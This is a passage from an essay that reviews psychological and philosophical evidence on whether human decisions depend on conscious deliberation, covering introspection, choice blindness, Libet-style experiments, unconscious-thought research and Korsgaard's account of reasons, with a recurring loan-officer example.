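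In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had memorised "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorising a related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students tended to explain their answers in other ways, such as by saying that Tide was the best-known brand.

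Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an observer would, by applying common beliefs about why people make such choices. Later evidence has tended to contradict the strong form of this conclusion, that people's reports are no more accurate than an observer's guesses. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite several studies in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than observers did.

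Newell and Shanks also dispute what the stocking experiment shows. Shoppers examined the pairs one at a time, usually from left to right. Because the stockings were identical, a shopper who preferred each new pair as long as it was no worse than the previous one would end up choosing the right-most pair. She would then be correct to say that she had judged by quality and to deny that position had guided her. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

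They base this objection on a distinction between proximal causes, the thoughts that trigger a choice, and distal causes, the earlier events that led to those thoughts. A man orders spinach because he believes it is healthy, and he believes this because his mother once told him so. Even if he has forgotten what she said, he can still report why he ordered it.

The objection is plausible, but it rests on a conjecture, since Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. Even if it is right, the shoppers chose a pair because they believed it was better, and did not realise that the order of viewing had produced this belief.

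Newell and Shanks propose four criteria for an adequate test of awareness:

- *Reliability*: things that do not affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the answers either.
- *Relevance*: the questions should concern only the information that actually bears on the behaviour.
- *Immediacy*: researchers should ask during the behaviour, provided that asking does not change it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
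- *Sensitivity*: people should answer under conditions that help them to remember, for instance with the same cues in front of them as when they chose.

A question about position fails the relevance criterion if position affected the choice only by determining which pair shoppers saw last.

Experiments on social priming led to bolder claims. John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows (1996) asked students to unscramble sentences, which for some students contained words associated with old age. Those students then took about a second longer than the others to walk down a corridor on their way out. Bargh and colleagues tested a separate group of 19 students for awareness and found only one who seemed aware of a connection. They concluded that the words had slowed people without their knowledge.

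Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels for *Behavioral Priming* (2012), with 120 students, twice as many as in the two original walking experiments combined. They timed the walks with hidden infrared sensors instead of the original stopwatch. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds on average and the others took 6.39, a difference well within chance. When asked which of four pictures matched the sentences, those who had seen the old-age words picked the elderly person more often than chance would predict, which showed some awareness of the words.

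A second experiment tested whether the experimenters' own expectations could produce the effect. Doyen and colleagues recruited ten experimenters and told half of them that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make people walk faster. To strengthen this belief, they made each experimenter's first participant an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The ten experimenters then tested 50 participants. When the experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for people who had seen the old-age words and 6.52 for the rest. When they expected faster walking, the sensors recorded no significant difference, but the experimenters' own stopwatches showed that people who had seen the old-age words walked faster.

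This second experiment had only about 25 participants for each expectation, so its exact numbers deserve little weight. It still shows how an experimenter who expects an effect can create or misrecord it. Doyen and colleagues still think the words contributed to the slower walking, along with the experimenters' expectations. If so, participants may have responded to the experimenters' cues without noticing them, which would itself be an unreported influence. Walking pace is also weak evidence about decisions, because the participants were not choosing between options as they walked.

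### Choice blindness and the weighing of facts

A person can know which facts she considered and still be wrong about how they led to her choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's explanations of their choices by showing 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asking which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

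Participants noticed the switch at once on only about 13% of these trials. The figure rose to no more than 26% when it included trials where people later said they had suspected something. On the other trials, participants explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some cited features that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. The researchers called this choice blindness.

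Members of the same group later used the same trick outside the laboratory. In a supermarket, they asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly swapped the samples before asking them to explain their preference. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In a 2012 survey of moral opinions, a questionnaire reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Of 160 respondents, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many then argued for the opposite of their original answers.

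These experiments are clear evidence of post-hoc rationalisation, because people gave reasons for choices they had not made. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary life, where nobody swaps the options, or that the original choice was unconscious. Someone might compare two faces carefully, forget the details within seconds and then invent reasons when asked. The experiments test memory and explanation after a choice, so they are better evidence about whether to trust a loan officer's explanation for refusing a loan than about what she was thinking when she refused it.

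Research on how people combine facts examines the decision more directly. A psychologist could ask the loan officer to judge a hundred applications, then use regression, a statistical technique, to estimate how much weight she gave each fact. If she also stated the weights herself, the psychologist could compare the two sets. In a 1972 study that Newell and Shanks discuss, 13 professional stockbrokers did something similar with stocks. Their stated weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their choices, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Such results led many psychologists to conclude that experts have poor insight into their own judgment.

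Newell and Shanks think the method exaggerates the problem. Researchers usually ask for the weights once, after dozens or hundreds of judgments, which fails the immediacy criterion. Regression also assumes that people multiply facts by weights and add up the results, as the bank's scoring model does. An officer who refuses anyone with two missed payments and otherwise looks only at debt is following a simple rule that she could easily state, but she can't express it by dividing 100 points among ten facts.

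Better methods reveal more insight by people into their own decisions. In a 2000 study, family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs such as cholesterol-lowering medicines to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of inferred weights, including one based on their own decisions, and picked the three they thought most resembled their own. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a 2006 experiment, people learning a prediction task rated, after each prediction, how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings closely matched the weights inferred from their predictions.

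Even so, the doctors failed to recognise their own weights about half the time, so their insight was only partial. In related studies, the inferred weights predicted people's new judgments better than their stated weights did in almost every case. People seem to know roughly what information they use, but they seem unable to describe fully how they combine it.

### Libet's experiment

The best-known evidence that people are unaware of deciding comes from the American physiologist Benjamin Libet, who published his main experiment with colleagues in 1983. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and were asked to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, without planning when. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity before the movement,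 and electrodes on one arm recorded when the muscle became active.

Libet averaged about 40 trials, aligned to the moment of movement, because the brain signal on a single trial is too noisy to read. The average showed a readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved. Participants reported feeling the wish to move about 200 milliseconds before the movement, roughly a third of a second after the build-up began. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of it, but he thought the person could still consciously veto the act.

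Twenty-five years later, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) reported a much longer gap. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button with the left or right index finger whenever they wished. They watched a stream of letters and afterwards reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. The researchers trained a pattern-recognition program to predict from the scans which button each person would press. Activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex predicted the choice up to seven seconds before the reported decision.

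However, the predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the decision had been complete seven seconds early, one might expect better predictions, although the scanner's coarse signal could also limit accuracy. The result fits equally well with a weaker explanation, that early brain activity may tilt a person slightly towards one hand but leave the decision open until much later.

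Both experiments also depend on people accurately reporting the position of a moving clock, or the letter on a screen, when they became aware of their intention to move. Errors in these reports matter less for a gap of several seconds than for Libet's gap of about 350 milliseconds.

### Random fluctuations and choices that matter

Libet assumed that the brain makes its decision when the build-up starts. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the decision comes much later, when fluctuating brain activity happens to cross a threshold. They adapted a model that psychologists use for perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape in fog is a car. In the perceptual version, evidence accumulates until there is enough to trigger a response.

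In Schurger's model, the running total *x* starts at zero and changes at each small time step Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise.

The constant *I* is a steady push towards moving, which represents the task's requirement that the participant move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak, which drains a fixed proportion of the total. The noise is a random amount that may be positive or negative. Without noise, the total rises and levels off at *I*/*k*, where the leak cancels the push. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, the total levels off at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the participant doesn't move until random fluctuations make up the difference.

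According to the model, the readiness potential results from averaging. Researchers look backwards from each movement, so they select only stretches in which the total ended at the threshold. The total must usually have been rising just before then. Averaging many of these irregular paths produces a smooth ramp, even though no decision was made when the ramp began. Researchers also rarely look for similar rises that were not followed by a movement.

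*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) warns that the evidence for random fluctuations is so far only indirect. The random-fluctuation model reproduces the shape of the readiness potential and the times people wait before moving, but a model with no randomness in its build-up can explain the data in a similar way. Haynes has a stake in this debate because he was the senior researcher on the 2008 scanning study, but the paper does not try to restore the readiness potential as evidence against free will.

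Bogler and colleagues also found that the model's steady push contributes more than its noise to crossing the threshold, contrary to a popular account in which the brain settles near the threshold and waits for a random nudge. When they ran 10,000 simulated trials with the published settings, 52.7% crossed the threshold within five seconds, while the push was still driving the total upwards. With the noise alone and the same threshold, the model took implausibly long to reach it.

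The steady push matters for interpreting Libet because his participants had agreed to move before the clock started. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) argue in *The performance of mind* that the participants had therefore already made a conscious decision to act, and that only their awareness of the exact moment of movement lags behind the brain activity. The paper, a perspective article, offers no new experiment on this point, but it describes the task accurately. Libet's participants consciously decided whether to take part and what movement to make, which left only the timing open. They had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so they were "picking" the moment, in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms.

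*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the readiness potential also precedes choices that people make for reasons. Eighteen participants saw pairs of charities on a screen and pressed a left or right key. In deliberate trials, they chose which charity should get $1,000. In arbitrary trials, both charities would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and finger movements were the same, so the main difference was whether the choice mattered. Occasional memory questions made sure participants read the names even when their choice had no effect.

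Participants took 2.33 seconds on average over deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds over arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices scored 0.91 for consistency with their earlier ratings of the charities, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while their arbitrary choices scored 0.52. They also took longer over deliberate choices between charities they had rated similarly, but the ratings did not affect the speed of arbitrary choices.

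Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices and none that they could detect before deliberate ones. The second result is less secure, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a signal. The researchers therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the presence of a signal with how well they fit its absence. A value of 1 favours neither, and values below a third conventionally count as moderate evidence of absence. The values were 0.47 for hard deliberate choices and 0.97 for easy ones, so the test was inconclusive. When the researchers measured the signal against a different baseline period in the recording, the value fell to 0.332, just below a third.

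The researchers changed the baseline because their model predicted a slow drift in the longer deliberate trials that the original baseline would not remove. Under the new baseline, the signal for arbitrary choices was still clear. In a separate analysis that doesn't depend on the baseline, they looked for a downward slope in the last second before the key press and found evidence against one in deliberate choices. However, 5 of the 18 participants individually showed such a slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The contrast between the tasks remained when the researchers compared the faster half of participants in the deliberate task with the slower half in the arbitrary task, which makes the difference in speed a less likely explanation.

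The readiness potential is therefore reasonably likely to be much weaker before choices that matter, and it may be absent. This weakens the case for generalizing from Libet's wrist movements to decisions about loans or careers. Those decisions could still begin unconsciously, because other unconscious activity could precede them without producing this signal.

### The dispute over awareness

Newell and Shanks reviewed the research and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. They group the evidence by what a person might be unaware of. A doctor, for example, might not notice feedback about her past diagnoses, the connection between a symptom and an illness, or the symptom itself. She might notice the symptoms but not know how she combines them, or she might not realise that she is making a judgment at all. Newell and Shanks argue that researchers have not firmly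 established any of these kinds of unawareness, and they extend the criticism to experiments that claim people choose better when distracted from thinking.

Their article appeared with commentaries from other researchers, many of whom agreed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, accept that nobody has demonstrated a clever unconscious mind, but they think Newell and Shanks could lead readers to dismiss simpler unconscious influences. They also object to the immediacy criterion, because asking people to explain each choice as they make it may push them into a conscious strategy they would not otherwise use. Newell and Shanks reply that ratings during the 2006 prediction task did not change accuracy. However, people could have reached the same accuracy with a different strategy.

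McLaren and colleagues' best counterexample comes from their own laboratory. Participants learned by trial and error to press one of two keys when they saw green squares. Nobody told them that the squares differed in brightness or, in a later version, in hue. The researchers then tested them on a wider range of squares. People who had worked out which feature mattered did steadily better as the squares became more extreme, as someone applying a rule would. People who could not say which feature mattered did better only up to a point, then did worse as the squares became more extreme still. Pigeons trained on similar tasks show the same pattern, which psychologists call peak shift.

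McLaren and colleagues admit that their awareness test fails the sensitivity criterion. But the two groups differed in their behavior as well as their reports. Anyone who thinks both groups relied on conscious reasoning must either say the same of pigeons or explain why the same pattern has different causes in people and birds. This is a good reason to think that some choices come from learned associations that people cannot describe, at least in simple tasks that involve no explicit reasons.

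The dispute also covers the Iowa Gambling Task, a game in which players draw from four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run. In a 1997 experiment, players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly before drawing from them, when they could not yet explain what was wrong with them. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked more detailed questions and found that players usually knew which decks were better by the time they played well. McLaren and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that used similarly strict questions with a modified game and found that learning came before awareness, though they concede that it had low statistical power.

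Some commentators argued that researchers should presume mental processes to be unconscious until someone shows otherwise. Shanks and Newell reply with an example in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*. A person presses a light switch because she believes that it works. If someone tells her that it is disconnected, she stops believing this and does not press it. Changing a belief that she can report changes what she does, which is the ordinary test of a cause. They say that nobody has produced an equally clear case in which a state that a person cannot report causes what she does.

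The light switch example shows that reportable beliefs can cause behaviour, but not that most decisions depend on them. Shanks and Newell concede that people may construct their reports after choosing, and that even a report made at the time may describe knowledge that did not cause the choice. They also define decisions narrowly. A pianist playing a practised piece does not decide on each note, they say, because habits continue without any weighing of outcomes. A hungry rat that habitually presses a lever for food will keep pressing even after experimenters have made the food unappealing by pairing it with poison.

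On that definition, much of what Moor's absent-minded driver does in traffic may not involve decisions. Excluding habits makes decision-making look more conscious, even though the psychology is the same. Both sides also measure awareness by what people can report, so their evidence bears on access consciousness and doesn't show how much felt experience contributes to a choice.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

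Although these terms are hard to define, a precise figure is widely cited, the 95% of decisions that Booch and colleagues said rely on System 1. A popular source for a similar claim is *How Customers Think* (2003) by Gerald Zaltman, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School. He puts the unconscious share at "95 percent or more of all cognition" and says that as much as 95% of consumers' thinking is unconscious.

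A decision can be conscious even if nearly all the processing behind it is unconscious. A shopper who reads a price label recognises each letter without knowing how, and then consciously decides that the coat costs too much. Later versions of the claim dropped the distinction between thinking and deciding. In a newspaper column on marketing, *Reaching the subconscious mind of the consumer*, Osorio (2007) quotes Zaltman as saying that the 95% covers "all our cognition and purchase decision making". Even a mocking review in Times Higher Education, *Sigmund fells trendy straw men*, treats it as a fact that people make the vast majority of decisions subconsciously, and its only criticism is that Freud had the idea first.

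The 95% figure is older than Zaltman's book. In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), which Zaltman cites in his notes, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson describe it as a rule of thumb among cognitive scientists that 95% of thought is unconscious, and add that the true share may be higher. Zaltman describes experiments, including the card game and a study in which background music changed how long shoppers stayed in a store but not how long they thought they had stayed. Such experiments can show that an influence went unnoticed, but they don't establish what percentage of thinking is unconscious, let alone what percentage of decisions. To measure either percentage, somebody would have to define a unit of thought or a decision, collect a representative sample and classify each item as conscious or unconscious, and neither book reports such a count.

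A count would also require each decision to be either wholly conscious or wholly unconscious. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, explains why priming experiments do not support that division. Suppose people judge whether words are good or bad, and a hidden prime makes them answer slightly faster. The experimenter compares the average speeds of two groups and correctly reports an unconscious influence. But each person may still have judged each word for reasons they were fully aware of. The prime stands out because the experimenter varied it and held everything else constant, so even a strong statistical effect can come from a minor cause.

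Stafford also points out that nobody, however rational and self-aware, could list every influence on a choice. A loan officer who does not mention the temperature of her office may still know her reasons for refusing a loan. If a hundred officers refuse slightly more applications on hot afternoons, the heat has affected their decisions, but missed payments and debts may still explain nearly all the refusals.

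The evidence therefore only partly undermines the premise that humans decide by conscious deliberation. People often fail to report what influenced them, describe their own weighing of facts imperfectly, and sometimes defend choices they never made. Some simple choices probably involve no conscious weighing at all, so the premise does not hold for every decision. But none of these experiments shows that conscious thought has no effect when people do stop to weigh reasons.

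## What does conscious deliberation add to a decision?

Suppose the loan officer lost the ability to deliberate. She would still read each application and feel inclined to grant or refuse the loan, but would act on that inclination without weighing anything. Psychologists can test whether people in a similar position make worse decisions, which bears on the benchmark as a standard for deciding well. Philosophers have asked whether she would still be acting for reasons, or deciding at all, which bears mainly on the benchmark as a test of whether something makes decisions.

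### Experiments that changed what people thought about

*Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?* (Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, 2011) collects evidence that they do. The biologist Thomas Huxley had suggested otherwise in 1874, when he compared conscious thought to a locomotive's steam whistle, which reveals something about the engine but does nothing to move the train. The paper considers only experiments that randomly assigned people to think about something, or to think about it in a particular way, and then measured what they did. Random assignment matters because people who plan carefully may differ in other ways from people who don't.

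Some of the best evidence concerns planning. Psychologists call a plan of the form "If X happens, I will do Y" an implementation intention. In one study of women who wanted to examine their breasts for lumps, all of those assigned to make such a plan reported doing the examination, compared with about half of the others. That result relies on self-reports, but a meta-analysis of similar experiments found that these plans had a medium to large effect on whether people reached their goals. The content of the thought matters too. Students got better grades after imagining themselves studying hard for an exam, but not after imagining a high grade.

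Researchers often study how people combine information by giving them a second task that occupies their attention, such as memorising a long number. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game with two losing decks, people with little else to remember usually learned which decks were better overall, while those with a demanding second task seemed to base their choices on the most recent results. In another experiment, experienced musicians who counted backwards in sixes while improvising kept the beat and stayed in key, but their melodies were worse. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that conscious thought helps people connect events that are spread out over time.

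They make a similar claim about logic, partly because people doing a second task at the same time were worse at judging arguments whose conclusions conflicted with everyday experience. De Neys ran one of those experiments in 2006, but the later replications he describes weaken this evidence.

Conscious thought also lets people explain themselves to others, and having to explain can improve a decision. In an early experiment with a puzzle about moving disks between stacks, people who had to give a reason for each move did better than people who worked silently. A later meta-analysis, unpublished when Baumeister and colleagues cited it, found that thinking aloud did not affect performance, whereas explaining one's thinking slowed people down but improved their results. Group members who expected to have to explain their decision also shared more of the information that only they had, and their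 groups made better choices. Similarly, a loan officer who must give each applicant written reasons might read the applications more carefully.

Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, argue that the main role of conscious thought is social. They think it mostly deals with things that are not happening here and now, and that it influences action indirectly, by favouring responses that suit a person's culture.

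The 2011 review probably overstates the case, because its stated aim was to assemble the best evidence that conscious thought affects behaviour. It also appeared before most of the large replication projects in psychology. One experiment it cites relies on the theory that self-control runs down with use, and in 2016 a replication across more than twenty laboratories failed to support that theory. The findings on planning come from many more experiments, so they deserve more confidence.

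A more basic limit of these experiments is that a second task uses up working memory, so it interferes with much more than awareness. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that thoughts might have the same effects if they were unconscious, and that their review barely addresses this. The psychologist Ran Hassin went further in 2013 and proposed that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious ones can. Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, replied that he had left out failed replications and disputes about method. Goldstein and Hassin (2017), in a commentary on *Definitely maybe*, accepted some of this criticism but argued that even if people perform some function only when they are conscious, consciousness may not be what makes it possible, because a third factor could produce both.

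The experiments support the claim that people often make better decisions when they plan, compare outcomes over time and prepare to justify themselves. A machine that did none of these things would probably decide worse in some situations, but the experiments don't show that it would have to do them consciously.

### When analysing reasons makes judgments worse

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before they rated it, and the rest answered unrelated questions. The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons correlated with the trained tasters' ratings at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

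Wilson and Schooler thought that people often don't know why they like a jam. When asked, people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, such as its lumpiness, and then adjust their rating to fit them.

One objection is that experts can't determine which jam a student enjoys. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by letting students choose a poster to take home. A few weeks later, students who had analysed the reasons for their preferences before choosing were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not. Wilson and Schooler had also found that students who analysed their reasons for taking a course went on to enrol in courses that earlier students had rated lower than the comparison groups' choices, but Baumeister and colleagues note that the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two groups.

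The harm seems to depend on the kind of judgment. Schooler later found that people who had to describe their thinking did worse on insight problems, whose solutions tend to come suddenly, but not on other kinds of problem. Most of what matters in a loan decision, such as debts and missed payments, is easy to put into words, so analysing reasons should do less harm there than in judging jam. But an officer judging whether an applicant seems honest may be affected more as the students were. Requiring her to give reasons could then lead her to rely on whichever facts are easiest to report.

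### Choosing after distraction

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues argued in *On Making the Right Choice* (2006) that people should deliberate about simple purchases, such as towels, but leave complex ones, such as cars and houses, to unconscious thought. According to their theory, unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought and keeps working on a problem while a person attends to something else.

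In their best-known experiment, people read about four imaginary cars, one of which had more good features than the others. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes. The others spent four minutes solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards. When each car had 12 features, about 60% of the distracted people chose the best one, compared with about 25% of those who had deliberated, which is the rate expected from choosing at random. *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?* points out that the experiment had no group that chose immediately. Without one, we can't tell whether the distraction helped or four minutes of compulsory thinking did harm.

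News organisations, including the BBC, passed the advice on to the public. Attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results, and supporters of the theory argued that the effect appears only under certain conditions. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, therefore built those conditions into a much larger experiment with 399 students. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments. Every option had 12 features, shown one at a time for 2.5 seconds each. The best option had 9 desirable features, two had 6 and the worst had 3.

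Students spent three minutes on a word-search puzzle before one of the choices and deliberated before the other, half of them for a fixed three minutes and half for as long as they liked. They chose the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzle and 58.2% after deliberating, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an advantage of the size the theory's supporters had estimated in 2011.

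In six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, the combined success rates were 62% after distraction and 31% after deliberation. Distracted people therefore did about equally well in the old and new experiments. Nearly all of the difference comes from the people who deliberated, who did very badly in the earlier, smaller experiments.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also analysed 61 comparisons from published work, including their own. They found no significant difference in 45, an advantage for distraction in 12 and an advantage for deliberation in 4. The 12 came from studies with small samples and therefore less precise results. On average, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing, probably because journals had not published them. A standard correction, which estimates the missing results and adds them,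 reduced the advantage to 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14. The correction assumes that studies of similar precision should fall evenly on either side of the true effect, so the exact figure is uncertain. The large experiment, which does not rely on that assumption, also suggests little or no advantage for distraction.

Deliberation may be useful even though it did no better than a word puzzle here. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that most people had already formed an opinion while reading, so neither the puzzle nor the deliberation changed it. The task also leaves people little to deliberate about. As Baumeister and colleagues point out, it requires people to add up good features and involves no real reasoning. It even counts someone as wrong if she chooses a car with fewer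 good features because it has the one that matters most to her.

Research on doctors also doesn't provide good evidence for the theory that deliberation makes complex decisions worse. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) describes the published attempts to improve medical decisions through distraction as inconsistent.

### When experts can trust their intuition

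People may learn to judge well without deliberating through years of practice, but not simply by being distracted from a decision. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals with impressive intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had a long opportunity to learn those regularities from prompt, clear feedback.

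Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, at least for some judgments. People who pick individual stocks or forecast distant political events do not, because their environments are too unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence does not show whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure of a worthless one as of a skilled one. They retold a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself, and the cases that followed seemed to confirm his skill.

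The loan officer also has poor conditions for learning. Missed payments predict defaults to some extent, but a borrower may not default for years. The officer never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid, so she can't learn from mistaken refusals. Her intuition may have little value however experienced she is, and the same reasoning applies to a scoring model trained only on loans the bank approved. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern what a decision-maker has had the chance to learn, not consciousness.

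In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that when things are going normally, experts don't solve problems or make decisions at all. They described five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. A competent driver chooses a plan and weighs what matters to it. An expert simply sees what to do and does it. The Dreyfuses allowed that experts deliberate when the stakes are high and there is time, but thought they do so mainly by examining their intuitions.

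To support this view, the Dreyfuses had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second while he played at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. Several sports experiments cited by Baumeister and colleagues also fit it. Skilled golfers and other athletes did worse when they paid attention to their own movements, while novices did worse when distracted from theirs.

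Dulany (2011), in *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States*, holds that with practice, experts stop deliberating rather than continuing to do so unconsciously. One conscious state brings up another directly, as when a familiar set of symptoms makes a doctor think of a diagnosis. If he is right, an expert can make a conscious decision without deliberating.

Kaplan's game is only one demonstration, though, and five-second chess leaves almost no time for deliberation anyway. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made serious errors more often in rapid games than in slower ones, which suggests that extra thinking time helps even the best players. Klein's firefighters also do not fully fit the Dreyfuses' account. They rarely compared options, but they often imagined carrying out the first plan that came to mind and changed it if they foresaw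 a problem.

Dreyfus, a well-known critic of artificial intelligence, argued that computers could not match experts because they worked through explicit rules and calculations, as beginners do. This is nearly the opposite of the popular argument. On his account, requiring step-by-step deliberation holds machines to the standard of a competent learner, and human experts regularly decide well without meeting that standard.

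### The regress argument

Many philosophers have thought that people act for reasons by deliberating first. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2012), in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons*, argue that this can't be true in general. Gilbert Ryle had used a similar argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that intelligent action always requires prior theorising. Applied to the loan officer, the argument runs as follows:

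1. Suppose that the officer refuses a loan for a reason only if she has first deliberated about whether to refuse it.
2. Deliberating is itself something she does. She turns her attention to the applicant's debts, asks herself what the bank's policy says, and stops when she has considered enough.
3. She does these things for reasons. She looks at the debts, for instance, because they bear on whether the applicant can repay.
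4. By the first step, she must therefore have deliberated beforehand about how to deliberate.
5. That earlier deliberation was also something she did for reasons, so it required a still earlier one, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations, yet people do act for reasons. So the supposition in the first step is false.

Someone might reject the third step and say that deliberation merely happens to people, as digestion does. But it is then hard to see how deliberation could make the refusal an action done for a reason. If a process that doesn't respond to reasons can do this, the officer's immediate inclination to refuse might do it too. Someone might instead exempt the first deliberation in the series, but this concedes that people can do at least one thing for reasons without deliberating first.

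Arpaly and Schroeder think deliberation improves people's existing ability to respond to reasons. Stopping to think may help a person remember a relevant fact or notice an alternative.

This is a strong argument against the episode version of the benchmark as a test of whether something decides for reasons. The capacity version avoids the endless series, because the officer can have the ability to deliberate without using it. But its defenders must then accept that she sometimes responds to reasons without deliberating, which again raises the question of why an unused ability should matter. The argument has no bearing on whether deliberation improves decisions, or on whether a bank should require it before refusing a loan.

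### Is "I'll do it" a decision?

Even when someone does deliberate, the decision itself may not be conscious. Peter Carruthers argues this in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2007). Suppose the officer weighs the application and then says to herself, "I'll refuse it." This silent sentence seems to be her decision, and she is certainly aware of it.

Carruthers holds that a decision must settle what to do, leaving only how to do it to be worked out. The silent sentence can't do that by itself. It is imagined speech, which the officer's mind must first interpret as a commitment, and she must also want to keep that commitment. The sentence leads her to refuse only in combination with this interpretation and this desire, which both operate unconsciously. So the sentence either expresses a decision she has already made unconsciously or contributes to one she makes afterwards, but it is not the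 decision itself.

If Carruthers is right, humans fail any benchmark that requires both conscious deliberation and a conscious act of deciding. A language model that writes "I will refuse the loan" before refusing it would not be in a worse position than a human merely because the sentence and the decision are distinct.

His argument depends on a strict idea of what settles a question. When a chairman says "The meeting is closed", his words close the meeting, but only because everyone understands them and accepts his authority. The officer's silent sentence might likewise be her decision because unconscious interpretation and desire support it. Keith Frankish defends a view of this kind in *Mind and Supermind* (2004), which treats conscious decisions as commitments that people carry out because of unconscious attitudes. This reply seems plausible, but it makes a conscious decision depend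 heavily on processes the person does not observe.

### Does reflection turn impulses into reasons?

The best philosophical case for the benchmark comes from Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that an animal acts on its strongest desire because it cannot question that desire. People are aware of their desires as desires and can step back from them. After stepping back, a person is no longer moved automatically by a desire and has to ask whether it is a reason to act. The desire becomes a reason if she endorses it on reflection.

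Suppose the officer feels inclined to refuse an applicant who stammers and avoids her eyes. The inclination is only an impulse until she reflects on it. When she notices it, she can ask whether nervousness is a reason to refuse someone a loan. She may decide it isn't, because she would not accept a general rule of refusing nervous people. Korsgaard requires this kind of test because she thinks anyone who acts for a reason is committed to a principle.

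Her account gives awareness a specific role, which the experiments on planning and working memory don't do. People can question an impulse only if they are aware of it. If she is right, a system that can't reflect on its own impulses never acts for reasons, so it does not decide in her sense. The account also supports using the benchmark to judge responsibility, since a person who has endorsed a reason can be asked to defend it. It best fits the capacity version of the benchmark, because a person who could step back from an impulse may often act without doing so.

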